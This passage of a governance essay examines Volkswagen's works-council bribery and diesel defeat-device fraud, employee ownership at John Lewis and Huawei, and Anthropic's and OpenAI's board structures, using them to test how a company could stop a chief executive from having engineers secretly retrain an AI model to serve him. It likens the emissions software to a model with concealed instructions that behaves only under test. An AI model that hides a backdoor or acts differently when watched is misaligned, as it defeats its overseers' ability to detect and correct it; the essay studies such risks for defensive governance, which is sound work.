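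Volkert thought that some newly hired managers earned too much compared with other managers and himself, and asked for a raise. A commission of two company representatives and two works councillors, one of them Volkert, normally set the pay of full-time councillors. It had already more than doubled his. Hartz went around the commission because he wanted to keep Volkert's goodwill, and the favours grew over the next decade:

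- Volkert received eleven secret bonuses between 1994 and 2004, worth €1.95 million before tax. In 2002 his total income reached almost €700,000.
- Volkert's Brazilian partner received almost €400,000 under a contract that required no work. Volkert wrote the 19 sham invoices himself.
- Hans-Joachim Gebauer, a personnel manager, paid for private flights, hotels, jewellery and prostitutes, and claimed the money back as works council expenses. The trial court put the damage he caused at about €1.2 million.

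Hartz paid the bonuses through the managers' payroll department and told its staff to keep them confidential. When two employees raised concerns about the expense claims in 1997, he replaced one of them and told the successor not to check the claims. Eventually only Gebauer signed them. After Gebauer drank too much and made a scene in a Berlin hotel in early 2004, the chief executive asked Hartz to look into it. Hartz brought back the requirement for a second signature, and travel spending fell by 85%.

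In January 2007 Hartz received a two-year suspended sentence and a fine of about €560,000, according to IndustryWeek. A year later the court in Braunschweig sentenced Volkert to two years and nine months in prison and gave Gebauer a one-year suspended sentence.

It is less clear what Volkswagen got for the money. Hartz's lawyer said that Volkert had charisma and Hartz "bought it". The Irish Times' *VW worker in bribery case jailed* reported that the bonuses were meant to keep union representatives voting with management. But the trial court found that Volkert had not let the bonuses influence his work on the council. This finding is only partly reassuring, because a court can examine a councillor's decisions much more easily than it can identify questions he should have asked but didn't.

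*Untreue durch Zahlung einer gesetzlich nicht vorgesehenen Vergütung an Betriebsratsmitglieder* (Rieble 2008), a commentary on the Hartz judgment, agrees with the court that buying one councillor's goodwill is worth little because the council decides as a body. That seems too optimistic in this case, because Volkert chose which colleagues could join the evening entertainment on business trips, and his deputy and the council's manager also received cash.

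Rieble also notes that only the employer, the works council or a union can ask prosecutors to pursue someone for favouring a councillor, and that all three may be involved. Volkswagen eventually made such a request, but the Federal Court of Justice struck that offence from the convictions because two authorised signatories had signed the request, and the law required the company's executives to make it. The convictions for breach of trust stood.

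### What a works councillor may earn

Hartz had hidden his payments, but Volkswagen's next dispute over works council pay concerned money that an official commission had approved. Between 2012 and 2015 Osterloh, Volkert's successor, received annual bonuses of €432,600 to €560,000, on top of a salary that rose to €17,000 a month. Prosecutors charged four personnel managers with breach of trust over payments to Osterloh and three other councillors, which had cost the company more than €4.5 million.

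A Braunschweig court acquitted the managers in 2021 because they had believed, partly on legal advice, that the payments were lawful. In January 2023 the Federal Court of Justice overturned the acquittals and ordered a new trial (Bundesgerichtshof, *BGH 6 StR 133/22*, 2023). It held that overpaying a works councillor can be a criminal breach of trust even if it improves cooperation.

They also set a strict standard for what counts as overpayment. A councillor's pay must follow the pay of colleagues who had similar jobs and qualifications when the councillor took office. A promotion counts toward that pay only if most of those colleagues received one. Negotiating with executives as an equal does not entitle a former assembly worker to an executive's salary.

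Volkswagen responded to a court ruling by cutting the pay of several dozen councillors, according to WSWS (2023), a Trotskyist news site. One of them, a car mechanic by training who had worked only for the council since 2002, sued after his monthly pay fell from €7,093 to €6,454, according to Heuking (2025), a law firm. A regional labour court largely sided with him. The Federal Labour Court sent the case back, but held that the employer must show that its earlier raises were wrong, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Remuneration of Works Council Members*. An employer with wide discretion over councillors' pay could also cut it without a ruling, to punish them.

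Betriebs-Berater (2024) reported that the Bundestag changed the law in June 2024 with the support of every parliamentary group. Comparisons still normally start from the day a councillor takes office, but the employer and the council may now agree on a procedure for choosing the comparable colleagues. Under the bill, as Böckler Impuls (2024) described it, higher pay is not an unlawful favour if the councillor meets the company's criteria, including through knowledge gained on the council. This makes the rules clearer for honest employers, but it also leaves much of the detail to the employer and the council, who may both prefer generous pay.

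A company can also reward a councillor with a better job. Osterloh left the works council in 2021 to become head of personnel at Traton, Volkswagen's truck subsidiary. The council's next leader, Daniela Cavallo, faced rumours of a similar move and said in the Volkswagen Works Council's *MITBESTIMMEN! Extra* (2025) that "changing sides" was out of the question.

### The emissions fraud

From 2007 to 2015 Volkswagen sold at least eleven million cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test lasted. On the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The software is a close parallel to an AI model with concealed instructions, because it was designed to make the cars comply when they were being tested.

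In its 2017 plea agreement with US prosecutors, Volkswagen admitted that engineers had raised concerns about the software in late 2006 and taken them to a senior manager, who told them to go ahead and not to get caught. Outsiders eventually exposed the fraud, after researchers at West Virginia University measured the exhaust of cars on ordinary roads.

The scandal has cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *VW Loses Top Court Case Over Diesel Deal With Ex-CEO* (2025). German courts are still deciding who was responsible. In May 2025 a court in Braunschweig convicted four former managers of fraud (Connor, *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal*, 2025). That July it suspended the case against Winterkorn because he was ill (dpa-AFX, *Landgericht stoppt Verfahren gegen Winterkorn vorläufig*, 2025). A fifth criminal trial has six defendants (Rhein-Zeitung,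 *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess*, 2026).

Little public evidence shows what the employee representatives knew. German media reported in 2017 that Piëch had told investigators that in early 2015 he warned the other members of the board's steering committee, including Osterloh, about the American diesel problem. Those members denied it, and the supervisory board rejected his account as untrue.

Outsiders also do not know what the board asked the executives before the scandal broke. The board hired the law firm Jones Day to investigate, but Volkswagen never published the full findings. Just after Winterkorn resigned, Osterloh wrote to staff that the company needed a climate in which people could raise problems openly with their superiors, so the works council, despite its power, had evidently not created one.

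### The case against codetermination

Elson, Ferrere and Goossen (2015), in *The Bug At Volkswagen*, accept that the main cause of the scandal was misconduct across the company. They argue that the make-up of the board allowed a culture to develop in which such misconduct could happen. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. A board supervises managers, who supervise staff. If staff representatives sit on the board, they help to supervise themselves, and the board becomes less strict about everything, including obeying the law.
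2. Shareholder representatives respond by settling matters with management informally. The full board meets less often, receives its papers late and grows too large to work well, so it learns less.
3. The families' control protected Piëch from takeovers and rebellious shareholders. He personally bore little of the cost of his decisions and could pursue size over profit, with the aim of overtaking Toyota.
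4. Lower Saxony wanted jobs, and so did the employees. Growth provided them.
5. Owners, state, staff and management therefore wanted the same thing. Checking whether a company obeys the law requires some distrust between those groups, and nobody on the board had much reason for it.

The fifth step is the most convincing, and the events of April 2015 support it. Osterloh praised Winterkorn at the time for an "unprecedented success story".

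The first two steps are weaker. Elson and colleagues do not show that any employee member blocked a question about emissions or that the board would have received honest answers. If shareholder representatives dealt with management informally, they had better access to information than the employee members, and they did not stop the fraud either. Piëch was an engineer who had run the company for nine years. The growth target was his, and he might well have pursued it with a board elected entirely by shareholders.

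ECGI's *Did the German stakeholder model fail in Wirecard and Volkswagen* likewise puts the scandal down to aggressive expansion, a hierarchical culture and a close-knit group of owners. Expansion and hierarchy are common in companies without employee directors.

Nobody has established how far up the company knowledge of the software went, but it was certainly not widespread among the staff. If the people who knew kept it from the board, changing who sat on the board would have made no difference unless the new members had their own source of information.

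Unlike Volkswagen, the payments company Wirecard had only shareholder representatives on its supervisory board, and the board still missed the company's fraud. This shows that a board without employee members does not reliably catch fraud, but it does not show that employee members would have caught it.

Two famous cases cannot show whether fraud is more common at companies with employee directors. Suppose that one large company in a hundred commits a major fraud, whether or not employees sit on its board. If 300 companies have employee directors and 100 do not, the first group will produce three scandals and the second will produce one. A fair comparison would also have to account for size, because German law gives employees the most board seats in the largest companies, which sell more and deal with more regulators, and so have more opportunities for fraud.

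### Favours, shared interests and ignorance

Volkswagen's employee representatives could have failed as a check for several reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

Hartz's favours gave Volkert a personal reason not to upset management. The best protection is to stop executives from setting the pay of the representatives who oversee them, and to publish that pay. An auditor who reports to the whole board should check the representatives' expenses. Even the second signature helped considerably at Volkswagen, although Hartz had been able to remove and restore it as he pleased. Limiting how soon representatives can take a management job after leaving office would guard against promises of promotion.

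None of this would have helped in April 2015, when the employees had an honest reason to support Winterkorn, who was providing the secure jobs they wanted. A board can reduce this problem by including members who gain nothing from growth, and by giving compliance staff a budget and direct access to the board that management cannot take away. Without these measures, a regulator has to provide the check.

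Ignorance is a separate problem, because even honest and independent representatives cannot act on a fraud they don't know about. They need engineers who can safely report to them, a right to inspect the product, and experts who can interpret what an inspection finds. Independent testing also helps if the testers can observe the product in normal use, as the West Virginia researchers did.

The shared interest that Elson and colleagues describe would be stronger at an AI company whose staff own a lot of shares. A Volkswagen worker's stake in the company was mainly their job. An AI engineer might hold shares worth $5 million, and would lose $1.5 million if a scandal cut the price by 30%. An employee director elected by such engineers would hear from many who would rather deal with the problem quietly.

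A model that secretly serves the chief executive works against the shareholders, though, so staff who own shares have a financial reason to stop the project as well as a reason to keep it out of the news. They might support removing the chief executive on another pretext while the altered model stayed in use. Directors without shares would have less reason to accept such a deal. Anthropic's trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, could appoint such directors.

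Favours would also be easy to arrange at an AI company. A chief executive could offer a staff representative a larger share grant, a senior research post or early access to the best model, and call it ordinary recognition of talent. A pay rule like Germany's would be hard to apply where colleagues with the same job title earn very different amounts.

### The five engineers at a company like Volkswagen

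If an AI company had Volkswagen's board and works council, and its chief executive asked the five engineers for a private model, the works council would have plenty of staff and easy access to the executives, but it would still depend on one of the five to come forward. In 2006, Volkswagen's engineers took their concerns to a manager above them, who could order them to continue. A works council could make engineers more likely to come forward by offering them a confidential contact with technical training, provided they trusted the council's leaders not to pass the report to the chief executive.

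They would have reason to be careful. According to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Gericht*, two Volkswagen managers had to leave after internal reports reached the authorities and the press, and in November 2026 a court ordered the company to pay about €300,000 in back salary. A court can restore lost pay, but usually long after the person has left the company.

An AI company could adapt the Volkswagen Act's rule on plants and require 14 of its 20 board members to approve any change to whose interests its strongest model serves. Seven members could then block the change. But this rule would be easier to evade than Volkswagen's, because five engineers can retrain a model without asking the board, while a company cannot build or move a car factory in secret. The company would therefore also need a technical lock that prevents anyone from starting such a training run without proof of the board's approval.

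The power to remove the chief executive would be the strongest of the four. The employees and the state would together have enough votes to do it, if they were willing to vote against someone who had been good for jobs. At Volkswagen, Winterkorn resigned within a week of the American authorities' announcement. By then outsiders had the evidence, because they could buy one of the cars and drive it.

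## John Lewis and Huawei: employee ownership with and without control

Volkswagen's employee directors shared their board with two families who controlled half the company's votes. Staff who own their company have no outside shareholders to persuade, so they might be able to dismiss a chief executive by themselves. The John Lewis Partnership, a British retailer, and Huawei, the Chinese technology company, both describe themselves as wholly employee-owned. John Lewis staff elect a council that can dismiss the chair. Huawei staff elect representatives who choose the board, but the founder can veto the candidates.

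### A claim on profits and a vote

A share normally gives its holder both economic and voting rights. The holder receives part of the profits and of whatever remains if the company closes, and can vote on who sits on the board and on major changes such as a merger. A company can give its staff the economic rights without the voting rights, and its leaders then lose very little control.

Staff usually own a company in one of three ways:

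- Shares held directly: each employee owns shares in their own name, normally with votes unless the company issues a non-voting kind. If employees can sell to outsiders, their control shrinks as they do.
- Shares held in trust: trustees hold the shares for the staff as a group, and individual employees have nothing to sell. What the staff can decide depends on the trust's rules and on who chooses the trustees.
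- Cooperative membership: each worker who joins gets one vote, however much money they have put in, and gives it up on leaving.

American employee stock ownership plans, a common kind of trust, can give employees ownership with little control. At a private company, the plan's trustee usually votes the shares in board elections, and the law guarantees employees a vote only on events such as a merger or a sale of the business. The board typically appoints the trustee, so directors can choose who votes those shares when they stand for re-election.

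### The chair and the Council at John Lewis

John Spedan Lewis, whose father started the business in 1864, gave it to its workers "present and prospective" in 1929. He did so through an irrevocable trust, as Cathcart explains in *The John Lewis model reveals the tensions and paradoxes*. Staff, whom the company calls Partners, receive a bonus in good years but have no shares to sell.

Lewis also wrote a constitution, which must not conflict with his two trust settlements. According to John Lewis Partnership's *The Constitution*, the document divides authority between the chair, the Partnership Board and the Partnership Council, which represents all the staff. CLEO's *John Lewis Partnership*, a case summary from Rutgers University, reports more than 3,000 elected representatives at all levels of the business, in a workforce of 83,900.

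The chair has traditionally been both the senior executive and the head of the board. The Council does not elect the chair, but it questions the chair twice a year, chooses some of the directors and selects the trustees of the constitution. It can also change the constitution if the chair agrees. John Lewis Partnership lists dismissing the chair among the Council's powers, and this does not require the chair's agreement.

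Under the constitution, dismissal requires a special resolution, not just an ordinary vote of no confidence. The resolution is generally understood to need the support of two-thirds of the Council's voting members, which would have been 41 people on the 61-member Council of 2023.

### The votes on Sharon White

In March 2023 John Lewis reported a loss of £234 million and paid no bonus. In a staff survey that month, 85% of respondents were not confident that the company could deliver its strategy. The chair, Sharon White, was also exploring the sale of a minority stake to raise between £1 billion and £2 billion. Retail Gazette's *John Lewis Partnership trustees could block dilution plans* (2023) reported that a sale would require changing the constitution, and that the trustees would have to accept the change before the Council voted on it.

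On 10 May the Council voted on two questions, which Personnel Today set out beforehand:

- Did it have confidence in the Partnership's progress under the chair's leadership over the past year? The Council said no.
- Could it support White to take the business forward? The Council said yes.

The Grocer reported that 55 of the 61 members took part and found the second result more surprising. Neither vote could have removed White from the job. The Council's president, Chris Earnshaw, told The Grocer that members had not supported a year with "a full-year loss and no partner bonus". On the same day, White promised that John Lewis would always be employee-owned (Saker-Clark, 2023, *‘John Lewis will always be employee-owned’ boss pledges as staff give backing*).

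That October, White announced that she would not seek a second five-year term. She left in September 2024 without selling a stake, having served for less time than any previous chair. The company had returned to profit by March 2024 but again paid no bonus, as Prakash (2024) reported in *The end for the partnership model?*.

### A power that nobody has used

No Council has ever dismissed a chair, but we can't tell from that whether the rule works. It could be that chairs take care to keep the Council's support, or that 41 members are never likely to agree.

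Votes that fell short of dismissal give a better idea of the Council's influence. White's predecessor, Charlie Mayfield, faced secret votes in two consecutive years. Just under two-thirds of members supported him in the first and more than 75% in the second, according to Retail Gazette's *John Lewis employee council holds secret vote*. The Council then had 65 members. If all took part in the first vote, at least 22 withheld their support, half the 44 needed for dismissal.

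The Council had not voted on a chair for more than a decade before that first vote on Mayfield. By 2023 it was voting on the chair twice a year. Regular votes make criticism less dramatic, because nobody has to start a rebellion to force a vote, and they show a chair how much support is left. White's promise and early departure suggest that a Council can influence a chair well before it has enough votes to dismiss one, although the losses and bad publicity might have had the same effect without the Council.

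The Council was reacting to things every employee already knew. Its members could read the accounts and see that their bonus was missing. None of these votes tested whether a council can discover something its chair is hiding, or whether members would believe a colleague who reported it.

At two other employee-owned businesses, removing a leader is a more ordinary decision. Mondragon is a federation of worker cooperatives in Spain's Basque Country. Each cooperative's members elect a governing council at a general assembly, with one vote each. The assembly can remove council members, and the council appoints and can dismiss the chief executive. Scott Bader, a British chemical company, belongs to a charity, the Scott Bader Commonwealth, whose members are the company's staff. E. F. Schumacher, an economist who served on Scott Bader's board, wrote in *Small Is Beautiful* (1973) that the Commonwealth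 could confirm or withdraw the appointment of directors.

### Who votes at Huawei

Of the companies that say their staff own them, Huawei comes closest to being a large AI company. It designs the Ascend line of AI chips and develops its own Pangu AI models. Its 2025 annual report uses the term "AI" 421 times, according to DIGITIMES's *Huawei 2025 annual report reveals why its AI strategy starts with infrastructure*.

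On paper, a holding company with two shareholders owns Huawei's operating business. One is the founder and chief executive, Ren Zhengfei, with nearly 0.59% at the end of 2025. The other is a trade union committee, which holds the rest for 169,054 current and retired employees, according to Huawei's *Corporate Fact Sheet*. The company has 213,000 employees. Employees in the scheme receive what Huawei calls virtual shares, which pay dividends but which they cannot transfer.

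Huawei's shareholding employees elect a Representatives' Commission of up to 115 people every five years, with one vote per share. The Commission then elects the board and a supervisory board, with one vote per person. The Commission met once in 2023, according to Huawei's *Shareholders & Representatives*.

The people who run Huawei are also well represented among those who elect its boards. The company's published list of about 100 representatives includes 16 of the 17 directors named in its fact sheet and all 15 members of the supervisory board. DIGITIMES's *Huawei elevates consumer chief Gang He to board* (2026) reported that Gang He, the head of the consumer business, joined the board in October 2026 after another director left the company. Gang He was already on the list.

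Voting by share favours senior staff, who generally hold more shares. Suppose 100 managers have 50,000 shares each and 900 other employees have 5,000 each. The managers cast 5 million votes and everyone else casts 4.5 million, so the managers can win every seat despite being a tenth of the staff. If each person had one vote, the other employees would outvote them nine to one.

### Do the staff own Huawei?

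Balding and Clarke (2019), in *Who Owns Huawei?*, argued that they do not. Their reasoning ran as follows:

1. Staff have no registered shares. They have a contract that pays them part of the profits and that normally ends when they leave. In a 2018 court case in Shanghai over a couple's assets, Huawei itself wrote that an employee's holding consisted of "virtual limited shares".
2. The registered owner is a trade union committee, whose internal rules nobody outside has seen.
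3. In China, management or a higher-level union appoints union officials, so the staff do not control the committee.
4. If a Chinese union dissolves, its assets go to the union above it and not to its members.
5. Staff do vote for the Representatives' Commission, but only under a contract that Huawei could break, at the cost of damages at most.

Balding and Clarke added that if the committee works like an ordinary Chinese union, the state may effectively own Huawei, because the Communist Party controls the national union federation. This suggestion got most of the attention, but it is the paper's weakest part because it depends on the committee making decisions it probably does not make.

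Ten days after the paper's first version appeared, the secretary of Huawei's board, Jiang Xisheng, answered it in a press interview that Huawei (2019) published. Jiang said staff buy their shares with their own money at a price based on the company's net assets, bear any losses, and would divide what was left if the company closed. The union committee mainly runs leisure activities, such as basketball and photography clubs, and has no part in the business. Huawei uses the committee because Chinese law allows a limited company no more than 50 registered shareholders, and an unlisted stock corporation no more than 200.

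Two legal scholars largely support Jiang. Hawes, in *Why is Huawei So Strange?*, traces the arrangement to rules issued in Shenzhen in 1997, under which a union held shares only in name and had no power to make decisions with them. Wang Jun, a law professor in Beijing, calls the virtual shares an "extraordinary common stock" in a paper translated in Pekingnology's *Who Really Owns Huawei?*. Wang argues that they carry the main rights of ordinary shares, including a say in decisions.

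Jiang's argument about money is stronger, because someone who pays for shares and can lose money on them has more than a bonus scheme. Balding and Clarke also went too far in concluding that staff have no governance rights, since shareholding employees elect the Commission.

Their doubts about control are better supported. Hawes reports that 32 of the 115 seats on the Commission are "default" seats, which presumably go to senior managers automatically, and concludes that the company belongs to its employees as a group, with senior managers and Ren having the most influence. Hawes doesn't consider this misleading, because the managers are employees too. Western founders have similar privileges. By Hawes's figures, Larry Page and Sergey Brin held 51.3% of the votes at Google's parent company with 14% of its equity. This is a reasonable defence of calling Huawei employee-owned, but it doesn't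 help an engineer who wants protection from those same managers.

### Candidates, ballots and vetoes

Both companies have an elected staff body between the workforce and the top leadership. Huawei's Commission elects the entire board, a power the John Lewis Council lacks. Each body's power over a leader depends on more detailed rules.

Control over nominations matters most at Huawei. In *Written Statement for Charles Ding*, a Huawei executive told a US congressional committee in 2012 that every current shareholding employee could vote for representatives and stand as one. However, Ren can veto nominations to both boards, so the Commission can reject a candidate he likes but cannot elect anyone he has vetoed.

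Ren's veto also covers capital increases, changes to the capital structure and amendments to Huawei's main governance documents. TechNode's *Huawei's stance on ownership spurs further doubt about company control* (2019) reported that the veto applies to decisions of both the Commission and the board. Jiang stressed that Ren can block such decisions but cannot make them alone, and Wang describes this as a system of checks and balances. The checks are uneven, though, because Ren can veto any amendment that would abolish his veto. The chair of John Lewis has a similar power over amendments, but the Council can dismiss the chair and wait for a successor who will accept the change.

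Since 2013, Huawei's rules have also allowed employees who together hold 15% of the votes to block some important decisions, according to Hawes, who was not certain that the company had put this into practice. In the example above, it would take 285 of the 900 ordinary employees to block a decision. They would have to find each other first, and they could only block a decision they had heard about.

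Votes can also be more frequent at John Lewis, where the Council can give its opinion of the chair every six months. Huawei's staff vote every five years, and it is unclear whether they can force a vote in between.

The John Lewis Council voted on Mayfield by secret ballot, which protects people who vote against their boss. Secrecy would be harder to ensure in Huawei's staff elections, whatever the rules, because votes are counted by share. If only one employee in a department holds 61,300 shares, a ballot worth 61,300 votes identifies that person.

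### When safety costs the owners money

Employees who own shares might vote against a safety measure because it would make them poorer. Suppose an engineer has $5 million of shares in an AI company that is considering delaying its next model by six months. The delay would cut the share price by 10%. It would also lower the chance of a scandal from 25% to 5%, and a scandal would cut the share price by 30%. The engineer would lose $500,000 from the delay and avoid an expected loss of $300,000. An engineer thinking only about money would therefore vote against the delay, and would not consider any harm to people outside the company.

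John Lewis partly supports this worry. In a May 2023 vote, its Council criticised the previous year's performance because of the loss and the missing bonus, which owners naturally care about. A chief executive who misused a company's AI while profits were rising might never face such a vote. Volkswagen's works council likewise stood by Martin Winterkorn while the company was growing.

The strength of the conflict depends on what the employees own. An engineer who expects to sell shares within months, for instance after a stock market listing, has reason to care about this year's price. John Lewis staff have no shares they can sell, so bad news affects them only through later bonuses and job security. Huawei buys shares back at a value it calculates once a year from audited accounts, so rumours about a model would not immediately cost its staff money. The many AI engineers paid partly in shares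 are closer to the first case.

Employee owners also sometimes resist a plan for reasons other than money. Selling a stake would have brought John Lewis at least £1 billion when it badly needed investment, but White still felt obliged to promise that the staff would remain its only owners. Employees who turn down money to keep their own company independent might not do the same to protect strangers.

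A company could limit the conflict by giving each employee one vote on safety decisions, instead of weighting votes by shares, or by leaving those decisions to trustees who own no shares. It could also promise to buy back staff shares at their price before a safety delay, though this would be expensive and would leave other shareholders with the loss. None of these arrangements would make the people deciding better informed about the risk.

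Shares can also discourage individual employees from objecting. In the 1990s, Huawei's staff called theirs "golden handcuffs". According to Hawes, the shares returned around 70% a year, but people who left had to sell them back at one yuan each. Employees can now keep their shares when they leave if they are at least 45 and have worked at Huawei for eight years. A younger engineer who resigned in protest would still lose all future dividends.

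### The five engineers at an employee-owned company

Suppose the AI company in the test has John Lewis's constitution, a staff of 4,000, and a chair who is also its chief executive. If its Council has 61 members, there is about a 7% chance that one of the five engineers sits on it. If the company had as high a proportion of elected representatives across all levels as John Lewis, there would be about a 17% chance that one of the five was a representative. The engineers' colleagues would not learn about the project just by being owners of the company.

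An engineer at an AI company could raise a concern anonymously if the company had a staff magazine like John Lewis's, which has long printed employees' anonymous letters with management's replies. A letter asking whether anyone had altered the models used internally would reach the whole staff at once. It would also warn the chief executive, who could probably narrow the author down to five people.

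The Council could ask the chief executive the same question in person at the next of its two yearly sessions. Members would have to judge the answer without technical help unless the company gave them a budget for experts. If they used the company's own model to check it, they would be relying on the altered version. The work would continue in the meantime, because the Council cannot suspend a project. The staff could gain that power only by amending the constitution beforehand, with the chief executive's agreement.

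This company would be better than a German one at removing its chief executive. Given solid evidence, 41 Council members could dismiss the chief executive without any outside shareholder's vote. The engineers would need to persuade colleagues who mostly want the company to do well, but those colleagues would have no reason to protect a leader who was deceiving them, and they could vote in secret.

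At a company with Huawei's rules, the engineers would probably own shares and be able to vote for representatives. They might then have to take their evidence to a Commission that includes nearly all the directors. A representative who wanted to act would need support from other managers whose careers depend on the chief executive. If the chief executive were also the founder and had Ren's veto, the Commission could not elect a new board unless the founder approved the candidates. Ordinary shareholders' only remaining option would be to choose different representatives at the next election, which could be almost five years away.

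## Staff votes at Anthropic and staff revolt at OpenAI

As at Huawei, Anthropic's staff own shares but its founders have kept the final say on most matters. However, Anthropic also gives its employees a vote when others disagree about who should sit on the board. OpenAI's employees had no such vote in November 2023, but they still got their chief executive back four days after the board dismissed him.

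### Five classes of shares

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public, describes five classes:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | One per share, but together no more than 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
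| F (a single share) | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | "Certain limited matters" only | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The general vote elects three of the seven directors, and the trust elects the other four. The founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, so they can choose those three directors without other shareholders' support. Any four of the seven founders can decide how to use that share (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If no majority of them agrees, the founders' votes follow the split among Class A holders, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg,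 Elon Musk*. New shares cannot dilute the founders' 50.1%, which lapses only once fewer than three founders have remained at the company for 90 days.

The founders' control doesn't depend on their wealth. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $21 billion at the closing price on 20 November, and the seven together hold roughly a tenth of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, but would keep their 50.1% of the votes if they did. An engineer with Class A shares has money at stake but almost no influence. Anthropic warns in the filing that Class A shareholders generally can't change the result of any vote "regardless of how they vote".

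The trust is meant to be the independent part of this arrangement. It has places for five trustees, none of whom may have a financial interest in the company. When Anthropic filed its prospectus, one place was empty, and the four trustees included Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Trustees serve renewable one-year terms and choose their own successors after giving notice to the board's nominating committee, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The founders helped to select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thought this could either preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

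Trustees choose directors and give advice, but the IPO filing expressly denies them authority over daily management and strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

### The seventh seat

The trust reportedly lacks full control over its four seats. It needs the approval of the board's nominating committee to name a "designated" director or to remove one without cause. If the committee withholds approval, it can send the matter to the employees. According to Zinner, the approval requirement applies to one of the four seats.

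One seat is a lot on this board. Without it, the trust's directors and the founders' directors number three each, so the designated director can decide any vote that splits the two groups. Suppose the trustees have lost confidence in the chief executive:

1. The board votes on dismissal. Three of the trust's directors are in favour. The founders' three directors and the designated director are against, and the chief executive survives by four votes to three.
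2. The trust tries to remove the designated director. It gives no cause, because disagreeing with the trustees is not misconduct.
3. The nominating committee withholds its approval and refers the removal to the staff.
4. If the staff side with the committee, the director stays and so does the chief executive.
5. If the staff side with the trust, the director goes. The trust must then name a successor, and the committee could object again and send that choice to a second staff vote.

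While the seat is empty, the board is split three to three. Under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive broke ties on the board, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). If that rule survived the listing and applies to votes on the chief executive's own dismissal, the trust would gain nothing from winning the first staff vote until it had also filled the seat. The seat could realistically be empty, since one of the trust's four seats was vacant in early October 2026.

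In this example, the employees effectively decide whether the chief executive keeps the job, although they are formally voting on somebody else. They could not have raised the matter themselves. There would be no vote if every employee wanted the chief executive gone but the trust did nothing, or if the trust and the committee agreed on a director whom the whole staff distrusted. The John Lewis Council, by contrast, votes on its chair every six months, whether or not those above it are in dispute.

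The vote can only reduce the trust's power, because without a vote the trust could fill and empty all four seats as it wished. The reported rule gives staff no similar say over the three directors whom the founders choose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, therefore concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if employees side with them.

There is a reasonable case for such a rule. Four or five trustees who appoint their own successors and answer to nobody could make a serious mistake or come under the influence of a government or an investor. If they tried to remove a director for insisting on safety, the staff might be the only group with the knowledge and motive to resist. But the same rule would also help a popular chief executive whom the trustees had good reason to distrust.

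Much would depend on who sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to select a company's board nominees, but it exempts "controlled companies". Anthropic describes itself as one, though it could still choose to fill the committee with independent directors.

### How to count the staff

The filing's cover limits Class E shares to "certain limited matters", which does not specify how the votes are counted. If each employee has one vote, a new engineer has as much say as a head of research. If senior people receive more Class E shares, they could outvote everyone else, as at Huawei.

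The required majority matters just as much. Anthropic had around 3,000 employees in May 2026, according to *Anthropic*, Palazzolo's organisation chart for The Information. Suppose 1,800 vote, 1,000 for the committee and 800 for the trust. The committee wins if the rule is a majority of votes cast. If overruling the trust takes a majority of all employees, the committee needs 1,501 votes and loses. The second rule would protect the trust from a vote in which most staff took no interest, but would also make the employees' power much harder to use.

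Whoever writes the question has some influence over the answer, as the John Lewis Council's two votes on Sharon White suggest. Anthropic's staff might answer differently if asked whether the trust may exercise its power than if asked whether a respected director should lose a seat. Neutral wording, with a statement from each side, would help guard against this.

Delaware law gives employees some protection against the company abolishing their vote. A class of shares normally gets its own vote on a charter amendment that would harm its special rights, so Class E holders would have this protection even if the charter didn't provide it. However, Delaware courts have allowed companies to change such rights through a merger without a separate class vote, unless the charter rules this out. Stokel-Walker reports that changing Anthropic's structure takes the agreement of several parties.

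No charter can determine who the voters will be. Anthropic had roughly 300 employees in December 2023, so at least nine in ten of the 3,000 joined later, and managers who report to the chief executive hired them. If AI systems took over most research and the company shrank to 200 people, those 200 would hold the entire staff vote, and the chief executive would have considerable influence over who they were.

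### Four days in November 2023

In 2023 a non-profit board controlled OpenAI's business. Staff held units that gave them a share of the profits but no vote on directors. On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The same day they removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chair of the board, and he resigned.

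Over the weekend, executives and investors pressed the directors to reverse the decision, but the directors refused. Early on Monday, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research group. Employees then published a letter demanding that every director resign and that Altman and Brockman return. The signatories wrote that they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, which had assured them it had jobs for them all. About 500 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed by that morning, and the number soon passed 700.

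Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, also signed, although he was one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman. He now publicly regretted the dismissal. On Tuesday night the company announced that Altman would return under a new board. Adam D'Angelo was the only one of the four to keep a seat. Fortune (2026) describes the directors who left as the safety-focused ones and says the threat of mass departure forced the board to back down.

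The staff had a lot of money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital had been preparing to lead a purchase of employees' holdings at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its valuation at the start of the year. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, but it went ahead after he returned.

Microsoft's offer made the threat believable. People who threaten to resign usually risk their income, and each of them may worry that colleagues will stay behind. But Microsoft had enough money and computing power to take everyone and had offered to do so, and one of its senior executives promised to match their pay. The directors risked governing a company without staff, while the same people did much the same work at Microsoft, outside the non-profit's control. In Hirschman's terms, an easy exit made the employees' voice almost impossible to ignore.

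### Correcting the board or disabling it

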